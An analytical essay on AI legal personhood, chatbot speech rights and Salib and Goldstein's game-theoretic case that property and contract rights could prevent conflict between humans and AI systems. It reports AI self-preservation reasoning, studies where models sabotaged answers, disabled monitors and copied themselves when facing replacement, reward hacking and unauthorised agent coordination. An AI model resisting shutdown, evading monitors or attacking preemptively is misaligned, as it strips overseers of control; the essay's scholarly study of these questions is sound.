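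Rights also do not always free their holders from control. A ten-year-old who has inherited a house must still go to school, and regulators constantly inspect banks, which have more property than most people. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) argue that American law would allow a mandatory off-switch even for AI systems with the full standing of natural persons. Courts already balance one person's rights against the safety of others, and would probably accept a reversible suspension that preserved the system's stored state, though they might object to permanent deletion. When to use the switch would be decided through periodic safety reviews. Alexander and Simon neither support nor oppose building systems that merit such rights, and describe their paper as a plan B in case somebody builds them.

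Alexander and Simon's argument shows only that the law would permit an off-switch. A government might not use it if, for example, a company run by an AI system funded candidates who promised looser safety reviews. Alexander and Simon also suggest that a trusted AI system might carry out the reviews, which would leave people relying on one AI system's judgement of another.

The history of companies gives some support to both sides of the argument over whether limited rights lead to political ones. Companies' right to spend on elections grew out of rights granted for convenience, but they have almost nowhere gained the vote, though their owners have had centuries to press for it. In *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (2024), the former federal judge Katherine Forrest describes legal personhood as a lever people have used to control who receives rights. People still have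 that control. An AI system might press harder for rights than companies have, since a company depends on human beings to make its case and most of them have other concerns.

In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, Pasquale and two co-authors (2024) also oppose rights for robots, but they worry less about the machines than about their owners. They argue that corporate rights are the best analogy for robot rights, and that corporate rights have mainly let capital weaken workers, consumers and voters. On this view, an AI-run company that bought political influence would mainly increase its owner's power. This seems the more immediate danger while AI systems pursue goals that people give them. Hoel and Aguirre's warning applies better to systems with aims of their own.

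Salib and Goldstein (2026) say that refusing AI systems all rights carries risks too. They argue that giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue, which companies already have, would make violent conflict between humans and AI systems less likely. They would not give AI systems every right, so someone could accept their argument and still agree with Hoel and Aguirre about elections.

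### What the personhood bans would stop

State bans on AI personhood differ in their wording. Idaho's 2022 law bars granting personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, natural features or inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 law bars personhood for AI, plants, land, bodies of water and the weather.

*Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the *California Law Review*, reproduces an email in which Tammy Nichols, who championed Idaho's law and is now a state senator, explained her reasons. She wanted to protect human rights and individual accountability, and to avoid giving machines the same standing as humans or corporations in courts and contracts. Her mention of corporations suggests she meant to exclude commercial personhood as well as human rights. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill, Cody Maynard, was mainly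 worried about blame. He told Public Radio Tulsa, in *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and that the makers of a self-driving car should not be able to blame the car for a crash.

In November 2026, Hoel and Aguirre counted "at least four" states with bans, which matches Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Their count suggests but does not prove that neither Missouri's bill nor Maynard's House Bill 3546, which Oklahoma's House passed in March, had become law by then. Ohio's House Bill 469 lapses at the end of 2026 unless the legislature passes it first. In Kentucky, the Democratic representative Adrielle Camuel plans a bill under which AI could be neither a person nor a shield from criminal liability (James 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The legislature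 next meets in regular session in January 2027.

Courts in states without a ban also show little sign of recognising AI systems as legal persons. A 2021 survey of American rulings, cited by Alexander and colleagues, found little support among judges for extending legal personhood to new kinds of entity. But Bayern's method does not require a judge to extend it, because the LLC is already a legal person. A law that denied personhood to the program would not affect the company's. The bills in Ohio and Missouri come closer to blocking this method, since they would also forbid AI systems to own property or hold corporate office.

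| Arrangement | Personhood bans, as in Idaho and Utah | Bans on AI property and corporate office, as in the Ohio and Missouri bills |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system owns property in its own name | Prevent it | Prevent it |
| An AI agent manages an LLC | Probably allow it | Prevent it for companies formed in that state |
| A human owner follows an AI system's advice | Allow it | Allow it |
| A company publishes political messages that an AI system wrote | Allow it | Allow it |

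Even a state ban on AI systems holding corporate office may not apply to companies formed in other states, because American courts usually follow the law of the state where a company was formed on questions about who runs it. An Ohio court might therefore have to accept an AI agent as the manager of a company formed in Delaware, unless Ohio's legislature had clearly said otherwise.

### A minister without an office

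Albania appeared to go much further in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement. Diella had begun earlier that year as an assistant on the government's website, helping people obtain documents. Rama said it would make public tenders free of corruption. Diella addressed parliament by video while opposition members protested.

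Legally, very little changed. Under Albania's constitution, only someone eligible for election to parliament can become a minister, so a minister must be an adult citizen. President Bajram Begaj's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running a virtual minister, but did not appoint Diella to any post. Diella therefore had no vote in cabinet and no legal personhood, and human officials were responsible for any decision it produced.

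An AI system without a vote could still have political influence. If a prime minister signs whatever a system recommends, the system in effect awards the contracts, whatever the decree says. In October 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced 83 more AI assistants, one for each of his party's members of parliament, to follow debates and suggest replies. These assistants would need no office or rights, and a ban on AI personhood like Idaho's would not affect them.

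### Whose speech is a chatbot's?

In *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (2026), the political scientist Allison Stanger and the security expert Bruce Schneier show how the companies that own AI systems are already claiming constitutional protection for what the systems produce. They begin with a lawsuit by a mother whose fourteen-year-old son killed himself after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing in part that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. Judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025 because she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

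Other companies have tried similar arguments. When the parents of a sixteen-year-old sued OpenAI over his suicide, the company invoked the First Amendment and argued in the same document that it offered ChatGPT "as is", with no promise of accuracy. Elon Musk's company xAI told a Colorado court that its chatbot Grok's output was protected speech. Yet when Grok praised Hitler, xAI blamed a code update, and the apology appeared under Grok's own name. Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for its customer-service chatbot by telling a tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

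Stanger and Schneier object that AI companies want AI output to count as human speech when they claim rights, but as the machine's own doing when it causes harm. They point out that the First Amendment assumes a speaker whom other people can persuade, shame or jail, and that its usual remedy for bad speech is more speech. That remedy works poorly against a system that can produce millions of individually tailored political messages an hour. They conclude that words no person chose are a product, and that the company should be held responsible for them.

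The companies' argument has a stronger precedent than the essay might suggest. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The foreign senders had no First Amendment rights, so the Court relied on the rights of the people who wanted to read the mail. If courts treated AI output the same way, an AI system with no rights could campaign under the protection of its audience's rights. A government could then do little to limit how much political material such systems produced, even though speed seems to be the main reason they out-argue expert humans.

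Stanger and Schneier's test would still protect many uses of AI in politics. Suppose an AI system keeps the accounts for a woman who owns a chain of vending machines. It tells her that a bill on copying AI systems would raise her costs, drafts a letter to her state senator and recommends a donation to his opponent. She reads the letter, agrees with it and signs it. The system owns nothing and holds no office, and a person chose the words. None of the bans or bills in Idaho, Utah, Oklahoma, Missouri, Ohio or Kentucky would stop her, and it is hard to see how a free country could stop her.

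She can ignore the system's advice, and she is responsible for the letter if it is defamatory. But the system supplies much of the judgement behind what she signs, whereas Donaldson and Kymlicka's cow depends on a person to turn its wishes into politics. Being able to refuse the advice protects her only if she can still tell when it is bad.

AI persuasion could have a large effect if many people consulted the same system. If 300,000 people in an electorate of a million used one AI assistant, and it persuaded one in thirty of them to switch sides, 10,000 votes would move and the margin would change by 20,000. A bloc of 20,000 AI voters would change the margin by the same amount, but a law refusing AI systems the vote would not stop the persuasion. The effect on voters would probably fade within months, but an assistant that people consulted every day could repeat the persuasion before each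 election.

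## Does denying AI systems all rights push them towards conflict?

A country could deny AI systems all legal rights, not only political ones. That is roughly the position today, because the law treats an AI system as its owner's property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that denying all rights would make war between humans and capable AI systems likely. Their argument does not depend on whether machines are conscious. They ask what a system with its own goals would do if its owners could delete it at any time, and what the owners would do if they knew how it would act.

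The argument concerns AI systems that have goals that conflict with ours, can anticipate other people's decisions, and have "moderate power". Such a system has some chance of escaping human control but would take a serious risk by fighting.

### Why each side would attack

Suppose a company owns an AI system whose goals overlap with its own by 40%, and could replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The company will want to switch the old system off or retrain it. The law allows this, and if the system resisted, the police and the courts would take the company's side. But the system cannot achieve its goals, whatever they are, if it no longer exists, so it has a reason to stop the company and anyone who would help it. The company benefits from replacing the system, but everybody bears the risk of retaliation.

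Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AI systems, in which each side chooses whether to attack or ignore the other. An attack aims at permanent victory, because an enemy that recovered could strike back. For humans, attacking means deleting the system, retraining it or controlling it completely. The table shows each side's payoffs, with the AI systems' listed first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
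|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AI systems ignore | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

The AI systems do better by attacking, whatever the humans do. If the humans attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by attacking back and nothing by ignoring them. If the humans ignore them, the AI systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring the humans. The humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish an AI system for attacking would not help, because it already expects its owners to delete it.

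Only the order of the payoffs matters here, and that order rests on assumptions about war. Salib and Goldstein assume that the winner can use the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, that two attacks destroy more than one, and that it is better to attack than to be attacked. They recognise that other games are also plausible, but chose the prisoner's dilemma because theorists often use it for situations without law and because it is the hardest to escape. Its difficulty makes it a good test for a remedy, but doesn't show that humans and AI systems will actually face it. If a lone attacker got 2,900 instead of 5,000, perhaps because people had built better defences, each side would do best to ignore an opponent that ignored it. Peace would then be stable without any AI rights, if each side trusted the other.

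### Protection from harm

One remedy would be to give AI systems welfare protections, such as a ban on needlessly deleting them or changing their goals, but owners could still make a system work around the clock. In this version of the game, humans choose between exploiting the system and ignoring it, and the system chooses between attacking and obeying.

| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
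| AI systems attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AI systems obey | 1,500 and 3,500 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

Humans do better by exploiting the AI system whatever it does, and a system that expects this gets a payoff of 1,500 by obeying but only 1,000 by attacking. The result is an uneasy peace in which humans exploit AI systems and the systems obey. If humans were kinder and left the system alone, they would be less safe, because it could then get 5,000 by attacking them and only 3,000 by staying peaceful.

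This peace also depends on the exact payoffs. In the original game, humans who attacked a peaceful system got 5,000 and the system got nothing. Welfare protections transfer 1,500 of that to the system. The system obeys only if the transfer exceeds the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and humans prefer exploiting it to ignoring it only if they keep more than 3,000. Both conditions can hold only if the payoff for attacking a peaceful opponent is above 4,000. Salib and Goldstein show that at 3,999 the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no amount of protection keeps the peace. If humans transfer more than 1,000, they would do better to ignore the system, and a system that expected them to ignore it would attack.

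Even where welfare protections would make peace the better option for AI systems, the systems might not believe that the protections would last. Every improvement in their treatment costs their owners something, so the owners always have a reason to reverse it. People know that farm animals suffer, yet factory farming is legal and common. A system that expected to lose its protection next year would have a reason to attack this year. If a system can suffer, people may still owe it protection as a matter of justice, even if that does nothing for their own safety.

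### What a contract changes

Salib and Goldstein think private-law rights would work better, because trade can leave both sides better off. Suppose an object is worth 1 to its owner and 6 to a buyer, who offers 3 for it. The sale would gain the seller 2 and the buyer 3. But whichever side receives its part first does best to keep it and give nothing in return. Both foresee this, so there is no sale and neither gains. If a court would make the cheat pay damages, the temptation goes away and the sale goes ahead.

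Humans and AI systems could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because if either side broke it and won, there would be no court left to enforce it and perhaps nobody to bring a case. They could still make smaller contracts, such as one in which a system invents a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. If the humans failed to provide the time, the system would lose only that time and could sue for it. At present, though, the company that owns the system could forbid the deal, keep the proceeds or delete the system for proposing it.

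Contracts are of little use without the other private-law rights. An AI system without property rights could not keep what it earned, and if it could not sue for harm, its customers could threaten to destroy it unless it lowered its price. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the assets of wealthy merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones because they could not recover a loan once the Inquisition had imprisoned the borrower.

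In the model, each contract earns each side 3, and a successful surprise attack earns the attacker 5,000. An attack ends the game, but contracts can continue for as long as both sides exist. After 1,667 rounds of contracts, each side has earned 5,001, and every further round adds 3.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AI systems trade | 0 and 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

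Once AI systems have legal rights, humans face an assurance game with them. Humans do best to trade if they expect the AI systems to trade, and to attack if they expect an attack. Peace is then possible but not certain, and Salib and Goldstein do not claim that rights guarantee it. They see legal rights partly as a signal, because granting them shows that humans understand the gains from trade and intend to pursue those gains.

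Realist scholars of international relations would doubt that the law matters here, since they think states obey treaties only when it suits them. Salib and Goldstein reply that the people who would decide how to treat AI systems are mostly company managers, judges and police officers, who do not live in anarchy. A judge is unlikely to enforce an AI system's contract if the law treats the system as property, even if the judge thinks enforcement would be sensible.

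### How much trade, and how much trust

The model also implies that the more trade is worth, the less each side needs to trust the other. Let V be the total value of trade to each side, and let q be the probability an AI system assigns to humans trading. The system's expected payoff is qV from trading and 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q) from attacking, so trading is better when q is greater than 1,000/(V − 4,000). If V is 5,001, the system must be about 99.9% sure that humans will trade. If V is 10,000, it needs to be only about 17% sure. It is therefore not enough for trade to be worth slightly more than an attack, and Salib and Goldstein rely on it being worth far more.

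Their calculation leaves out the possibility that the two sides value later gains less, or that trade ends for outside reasons. They say in a footnote that allowing for this would generally just require more rounds. That is not right if each round brings the same gain, because the total then has an upper limit. If trade has a probability p of ending after each round, each side can expect a total gain of 3/p. The table assumes one round a week.

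| Chance of trade ending, per round | Chance per year | Expected value of trade | Trust needed for trade to be the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 30,000 | 4% |
| 0.03% | 1.5% | 10,000 | 17% |
| 0.05% | 2.6% | 6,000 | 50% |
| 0.10% | 5.1% | 3,000 | Attack is better even with complete trust |

A 5% chance per year is not high by the standards of the AI industry. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, less than two years after releasing it. A system that expected to be retired as quickly would have little reason to value decades of future trade, unless its rights prevented its owner from retiring it.

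These figures depend on invented payoffs. If each round brought 30 instead of 3, trade could survive risks ten times as high. Salib and Goldstein also expect the gains from trade to become astronomical over time, and if the gains grew quickly enough, there would be no ceiling on the risk trade could survive.

But growth also gives an attacker more to steal. In the model, a lone attacker ends up with 5,000 no matter when it attacks. Suppose instead that both sides save everything they earn, and that an attacker gets the 5,000, keeps its own savings and seizes half of the other side's. If the chance of trade ending is 0.05% per round, future trade is always worth 6,000. After 667 weekly rounds, or about 13 years, the other side has saved 2,001, and an attack is worth slightly more than continued trade. Both sides can foresee this, so each has a reason to attack before the other does. Contracts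 that grew every year would postpone that date, perhaps forever. Spending would also postpone it, because a system that used up its computing time as soon as it received it would leave little to steal.

### Why wasteful wars still happen

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some division of them that both would prefer to fighting. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, each can expect to get 40% by fighting. Any split that gives both sides more than 40%, such as 50 to 50 or 58 to 42, is therefore better for both than war. The 20% that war would destroy is the bargaining range. Salib and Goldstein use this example to show that even a misaligned AI system can gain from compromise.

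A bargain can still fail if neither side can trust the other to keep it. Suppose humans expect the AI systems' chance of winning a war to rise from 50% to 75% within a few years. Humans can expect 40% of what is at stake if they fight now, but only 20% if they fight later. By then the AI systems could expect 60% from a war, so they would refuse any bargain that left humans more than 40%. Waiting would therefore get humans at most what they could expect from fighting now, and possibly half as much. The AI systems could promise today to share everything equally forever, which would be better for both sides than war. But once they were stronger they would have no reason to keep the promise, and humans know this.

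This is a commitment problem, which historians have used to explain why a declining power might start a war while it still can. The Greek historian Thucydides thought that Sparta went to war because it feared the growth of Athens. Salib and Goldstein use the problem to argue against relying on welfare protections, which take from humans as much as they give to AI systems. Trade can solve the problem if it increases the total enough. In the example, if the total doubled while the AI systems were gaining strength, the worst bargain humans would later accept, 20% of the new total, would equal 40% of the old one, so humans would lose nothing by waiting. If trade increased the total by only half, they might still do better to attack early. Private-law rights could also speed up the shift in power that humans fear, since AI systems could spend their earnings on becoming stronger.

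Some evidence suggests that trade makes peace more likely among humans. A 1999 review that Salib and Goldstein cite found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as linking it to conflict. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other now have less religious violence. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The experiment is the most convincing evidence of the three because participants were chosen at random, whereas peaceful cities may trade more because they are peaceful. But trade has not always prevented war. Britain and Germany were major trading partners in 1914, and Salib and Goldstein themselves cite the First World War as one that fear of a rising power may have caused.

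### What people could still sell

The peace that Salib and Goldstein describe lasts only while humans have something to offer. AI systems might at first want land, power stations and computers, but after buying them they would need another reason to trade. People could keep an income for longer by renting these things out instead of selling them, but the argument ultimately depends on human work still being worth buying.

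Humans may remain better than machines at some tasks for a while, particularly manual ones, but Salib and Goldstein do not expect this to last. They rely more on comparative advantage, which can make it worth paying someone to do a job that you could do better yourself. In their example, a lawyer earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would need an hour and would charge $300. Doing it herself would cost the lawyer $500 in lost fees, so she hires the accountant.

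An AI system can copy itself, so it will not run short of time as the lawyer does. It may run short of computer chips or electricity, and which one it lacks affects whether it would hire people. Suppose the system needs five hours of chip time and five units of energy to repair a server, while a human repairer needs no chip time but uses 20 units of energy to stay fed and warm during the job. A system short of chips would hire the repairer, but one short of energy would do the repair itself and would also have a motive to take the energy that people live on. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this danger and suggest that a more powerful system might escape it, for example by developing fusion power.

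The conclusion that people might become very rich in such an economy is less secure. Comparative advantage means that trade can benefit both sides, but not that wages will be enough to live on. An AI system would never pay a person more for a job than it would cost the system to do the job itself, including any extra chips and robots. If those became cheap enough, the most it would pay could fall below the price of food. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, although horses could still pull a plough just as well. People may do better than horses because they can own property and vote, but not because of their labour.

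Salib and Goldstein suggest that people might adapt by learning new skills that AI systems would pay for. They concede that people can retrain only so quickly, and that a human advantage might disappear within years instead of decades.

### When rights would make things worse

AI systems could use private-law rights to buy weapons, influence or computing power. Salib and Goldstein accept this risk, but think it matters only for some systems. Low-power systems, which people can reliably control, pose little threat, and in their view a bank account would not change that. High-power systems, like the very strong ones Bales describes, would neither need nor fear humans. Salib and Goldstein write that "we are dead either way" if the first AI systems people consider for rights are already that strong.

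Rights can therefore make a difference only to systems of moderate power, which threaten people but still have something to lose. In the model such systems attack if they have no rights, so granting rights cannot make war more likely. It could make war more damaging by delaying it until the AI systems were stronger. Rights would increase the overall risk, according to Salib and Goldstein, only under three conditions:

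- The AI system has moderate power when it receives the rights.
- It can use them to increase its power substantially.
- Its power grows so much that it no longer fears a war or gains from trade.

They think these conditions are less likely to occur together than cases in which rights keep the peace, and they would attach duties to the rights to reduce that likelihood further. Salib has argued elsewhere that AI systems with goals may have reasons not to improve themselves quickly.

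Much of this reasoning depends on war being almost certain without rights. Suppose war is certain without rights, and humans would have an even chance of winning it. Suppose also that granting rights brings a 70% chance of lasting peace and a 30% chance that the AI systems become unbeatable and destroy us. Granting rights then raises humanity's chance of survival from 50% to 70%. But if the chance of war without rights were only 40%, humanity's chance of survival without them would be 80%, and granting rights would be a mistake. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Still, a reader who thinks the prisoner's dilemma overstates the risk of war has a reason to be more cautious about granting rights.

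It may also be hard to tell which systems are low-power. Salib and Goldstein say that a system should not count as low-power if it needs only some extra money to become dangerous, since it could also gain resources by persuading people or copying itself across the internet. They regard today's systems as too weak for real strategic competition with humans. But the unauthorised coordination among OpenAI's agents in 2026 suggests that even the companies that build such systems may not know how much those systems can control.

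### Two players or many

The model treats all humans as one player and all AI systems as another. Models of war between states commonly treat each side as a single player. Salib and Goldstein argue that this may be accurate for AI systems, because millions of copies with identical goals could act as one, and because the first very capable system might discourage investment in others.

Evidence for this from existing AI systems is mixed, since the agents in Andon Labs' simulation broke their agreements while those in OpenAI's test cooperated without being asked. If there were many AI systems with different goals, private-law rights might work better than the model predicts. An AI system with savings and regular customers would lose both if another system started a war, so it would have a reason to warn people. It would not have that reason if every system expected to be deleted.

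Having many players also creates a danger that the model leaves out. A single AI system that wanted something trade could not provide might start a war, however content the others were. Similarly, most of humanity might prefer to trade with AI systems while one company decided that it would be cheaper to delete its own. Salib and Goldstein's legal argument is most useful here, because a law that forbade such deletions would bind every company in the country, though not companies abroad.

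Groups of humans could also cause the conflict. If two hostile countries each built AI systems that served them faithfully, the systems would be in conflict because the countries were. Contracts between people and AI systems would do little to prevent such a war.

### Systems that accept being switched off

The model assumes that an AI system expects its owners to switch it off and would act to prevent this. Salib and Goldstein cite two studies in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that other systems with different goals would replace them. Models introduced subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable the mechanisms that monitored them, and tried to copy themselves to other servers. In one of these studies, such behaviour served a goal the models had been pursuing within the test, so the study is better evidence that models can work out the advantages of survival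 than that they would want to survive outside the test.

Caviola's willing servants would have no reason to attack first, so a world with only such systems would avoid the prisoner's dilemma without granting any rights. Salib and Goldstein would answer that nobody knows how to build them reliably. Developers reward behaviour during training, and the system may learn a different goal from the one they intended. In one case, an AI system that earned points for hitting targets in a boat race kept circling to hit the same ones and never finished. Another system learned to collect both apples and shields in a game with monsters, and kept collecting shields after the researchers removed the monsters.

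These examples show that training can go wrong, but they come from simple games. In practice, training is also unlikely to be either perfect or useless. If developers could make nine systems out of ten accept shutdown, rights might still be worthwhile for the tenth, though people might not know which one it was. But if all ten had rights, a system that could sue over harm might claim that retraining harmed it, and a developer who suspected misalignment might hesitate to correct it. Salib and Goldstein leave open which harms an AI system could sue for, but this detail could decide whether their proposal helps or hinders safety research.

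There is also some tension between assuming that developers cannot control what AI systems want and expecting trade to satisfy those systems. Salib and Goldstein imagine a system that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. It would be an ideal trading partner, because it always needs more computing time and does not care what people do with their own. A system that wanted humans to stop farming animals, or wanted nobody to have the power to switch off any machine, would be much harder to satisfy with computing time. Trade works best with systems whose goals need resources, and current training methods do not ensure that misaligned systems will have such goals.

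### Critics of AI rights

Hoel and Aguirre oppose almost any right for AI systems, but Salib and Goldstein's case for rights concerns systems that have already partly escaped control, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. If people can still choose not to build such systems, or can safely switch them off, Hoel and Aguirre have the stronger argument, since granting rights would give up control for little in return. If dangerous systems will exist whatever governments do, the argument for rights becomes much stronger. Salib and Goldstein agree that forbidding the creation of such systems might be wise, but they doubt that it is feasible given the competition between countries, and they ask what the law could do if development continues.

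The essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* proposes giving AI systems the autonomy they explicitly ask for and, in the long term, many of the rights of adult humans. It concedes that granting rights in response to signs of misalignment appears risky and would probably be very unpopular. Doing so might also teach other AI systems that threatening people brings rewards. Granting rights before any system had made threats would avoid this, but the public would then have less reason to agree.

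The private-law rights might not last, because humans would still make the laws and a future legislature could confiscate everything that AI systems had earned. Salib and Goldstein answer that this would be against humans' interests, since it would end a trade that was making them rich. That is a reasonable prediction about a government that thinks ahead, but not all governments do. The Portuguese authorities let the Inquisition drive away merchants on whom the country's prosperity depended. An AI system with a large fortune and no vote would have to trust human voters not to make a similar mistake. Salib and Goldstein take no strong position on whether AI systems should also have the vote.

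## Would the vote itself make peace more likely?

An AI system that can own property and enforce contracts has a reason to stay peaceful, but only while it expects human voters to let it keep what it earns. Salib and Goldstein therefore ask whether AI systems would also need political rights. They think the answer depends on what politics does.

Politics may mostly move money from one interest group to another, as when a tariff enriches steelmakers at the expense of car buyers. If so, the vote would in effect promise AI systems a share of government spending at other people's expense. Salib and Goldstein expect such a promise to do little for safety because the side that pays always gains by breaking it. They distrust welfare protections for the same reason.

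But politics also sets the rules for trade. Legislators decide what counts as property, which contracts the courts enforce and how much tax each trader pays. A government that taxed AI systems at 95% would make their property rights nearly worthless without repealing them. Giving AI systems the vote might prevent this, and so protect the trade that gives them a reason not to fight.

Salib and Goldstein make no strong prediction about whether the vote would make peace more likely, because plenty of people and companies do business safely without full political rights. American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and non-citizen immigrants. Yet non-citizens may not vote in federal elections, and the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Few governments tax these groups so heavily that their contracts become worthless,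 since the foreigners would stop trading and the country would lose too.

### Foreigners have somewhere else to go

Foreign traders and immigrants have some protections that AI systems would lack. A German company that faces a ruinous tax in one country can invest in another, and the German government can complain or retaliate on its behalf. Immigrants can often go home, and many can eventually become citizens. An AI system might manage to copy itself to a server abroad, but no government would have a duty to speak up for it.

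Foreigners without these protections have sometimes done much worse. In 1913 California barred immigrants who could not become citizens, most of them Japanese, from owning farmland, and voters tightened the law in 1920. Some families kept their farms by putting the land in the names of their American-born children, who were citizens. In 1972 Uganda's dictator, Idi Amin, expelled most of the country's Asians and seized their businesses, although they ran much of Uganda's trade.

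In both cases the country gave up large gains from trade. AI systems would probably resemble the Japanese farmers more than the German company, since they would be unpopular and have no route to citizenship. Citizenship helped the Californian families, which is some evidence that political membership protects property. Citizenship would have done little in Uganda, where votes no longer decided anything.

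### Why elites gave up power

Some economists think that giving people the vote has prevented revolutions. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the rich elites of nineteenth-century Europe gave poor people the vote, even though the new voters would then tax them, because the elites feared revolution and the poor did not believe their promises.

In their model, a rich minority rules a poor majority. The poor can always overthrow the rich, but in most years the upheaval would destroy so much that they would gain nothing. Occasionally, perhaps because of a war or a slump, revolution becomes worthwhile. The rich can then hand over money or extend the vote. The poor know that the rich will stop handing over money as soon as the danger passes, whereas the vote would let the poor set the taxes every year from then on.

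Suppose a poor household earns 10 a year, the highest workable taxes on the rich would add another 10, and a revolution would leave the household with 18 every year. Both sides value a payment next year 5% less than the same payment now. If the poor can threaten revolution in only one year out of ten, and the rich pay only in those years, the household's income is worth about 11.5 a year. That is less than 18, so the rich must offer the vote, which is worth 20 a year. If the poor can threaten revolution in nine years out of ten, their income with the payments is worth about 19 a year, so they accept the payments and the rich keep power.

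A group that is always dangerous therefore does not need the vote, because it can enforce the promise itself. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state decades before it became a full democracy in 1919.

The published proof overlooks the possibility that the poor might accept money this year because they expect the vote at the next threat, which would let the rich put off reform. In the example, waiting would be worth about 17 a year, less than a revolution would be, so the poor would still revolt without the vote. If a revolution were worth only 16, they would wait. The two economists corrected the article in a June 2018 working paper, *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction*.

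Much of the historical evidence comes from Britain. Prime minister Earl Grey introduced electoral reform in 1831 after two decades of riots, and said his principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". He also said he opposed universal suffrage. The Reform Act of 1832 raised the electorate to 813,000 and left about 23 million people without a vote. After an economic slump and riots in Hyde Park, a second act in 1867 raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Redistribution followed, as the model predicts. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to almost 19% by 1927, and school enrolment among ten-year-olds rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900.

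In Sweden, the Conservatives blocked full male suffrage in 1917 and gave way in 1918, when an economic crisis and workers' protests made revolution look possible. Germany became a democracy as its armies collapsed.

Acemoglu and Robinson also consider rival explanations. The Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli may have passed the 1867 act to win grateful voters, but his party lost the next election. Changing moral beliefs might explain reform, but Enlightenment ideas had circulated for decades before most of these countries acted on them. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing beliefs mattered more when British women won the vote, since suffragettes cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations but never came close to starting a revolution. If people came to believe that AI systems deserved a vote, they might likewise grant it without a threat of revolution.

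Their evidence comes mostly from four countries, and they describe the American record as more mixed. The French case also conflicts with their assumption that nobody can take the vote back. France adopted universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but a new law took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power the following year. An AI system might therefore doubt that its vote would last, though less so if humans needed its work.

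According to a footnote in the paper, extending the vote in the model to only some of the poor gives them no guarantee unless the poor become the majority of voters, because the elite can still outvote them. If the same holds for AI systems, a small number of votes would not reassure them, and enough votes to reassure them would put humans in the minority. In practice, smaller extensions of the vote can matter. The 1832 act calmed Britain for a time although it gave the vote to few people, and a small bloc can decide a close election. Still, a number of votes small enough to be safe for humans may be too small to protect AI systems.

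### Groups shut out of government

If exclusion from power causes violence, the effect should be visible in civil wars. Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010), in *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*, asked nearly a hundred experts to judge how much power each politically relevant ethnic group held in 155 countries between 1946 and 2005. They counted a group as relevant if an organisation claimed to represent it in national politics or the state discriminated against it. They then looked for rebellions in each group's name that killed at least 25 people in a year.

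| Position of the group | Years observed, all groups together | Rebellions begun | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior partner in government | 2,884 | 9 | 0.31% |
| Junior partner in government | 5,357 | 18 | 0.34% |
| Regional self-government only | 5,433 | 13 | 0.24% |
| No power | 7,482 | 45 | 0.60% |
| Target of active discrimination | 4,506 | 42 | 0.93% |

Overall, rebellions began in 0.66% of years for excluded groups and 0.23% for included ones. This overstates the gap, because the included groups contain some that ran the government alone or nearly alone, and the researchers assumed that those groups could not rebel. Without them, the rate for included groups rises to 0.33%, so excluded groups rebelled about twice as often. After leaving those groups out and adjusting for income, population, group size and past conflict, Cederman and colleagues found that excluded groups were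 about three times as likely to rebel.

Groups that had lost power in the previous two years had about 5.3 times the risk of rebelling that included groups had. Larger excluded groups also rebelled more often, presumably because they had more people to recruit. AI systems that could multiply might gain the same advantage quickly.

These figures support the view that exclusion is dangerous, but they provide little evidence about the vote, because the experts rated each group's share of executive power, such as the presidency, the cabinet and senior army posts. A group can vote in every election and still have no executive power. Catholics in Northern Ireland could vote for its parliament, but Unionists formed every government there from 1921 to 1972, and by then the Troubles had begun. Cederman and colleagues also found that democracies were no less likely than autocracies to have ethnic conflict.

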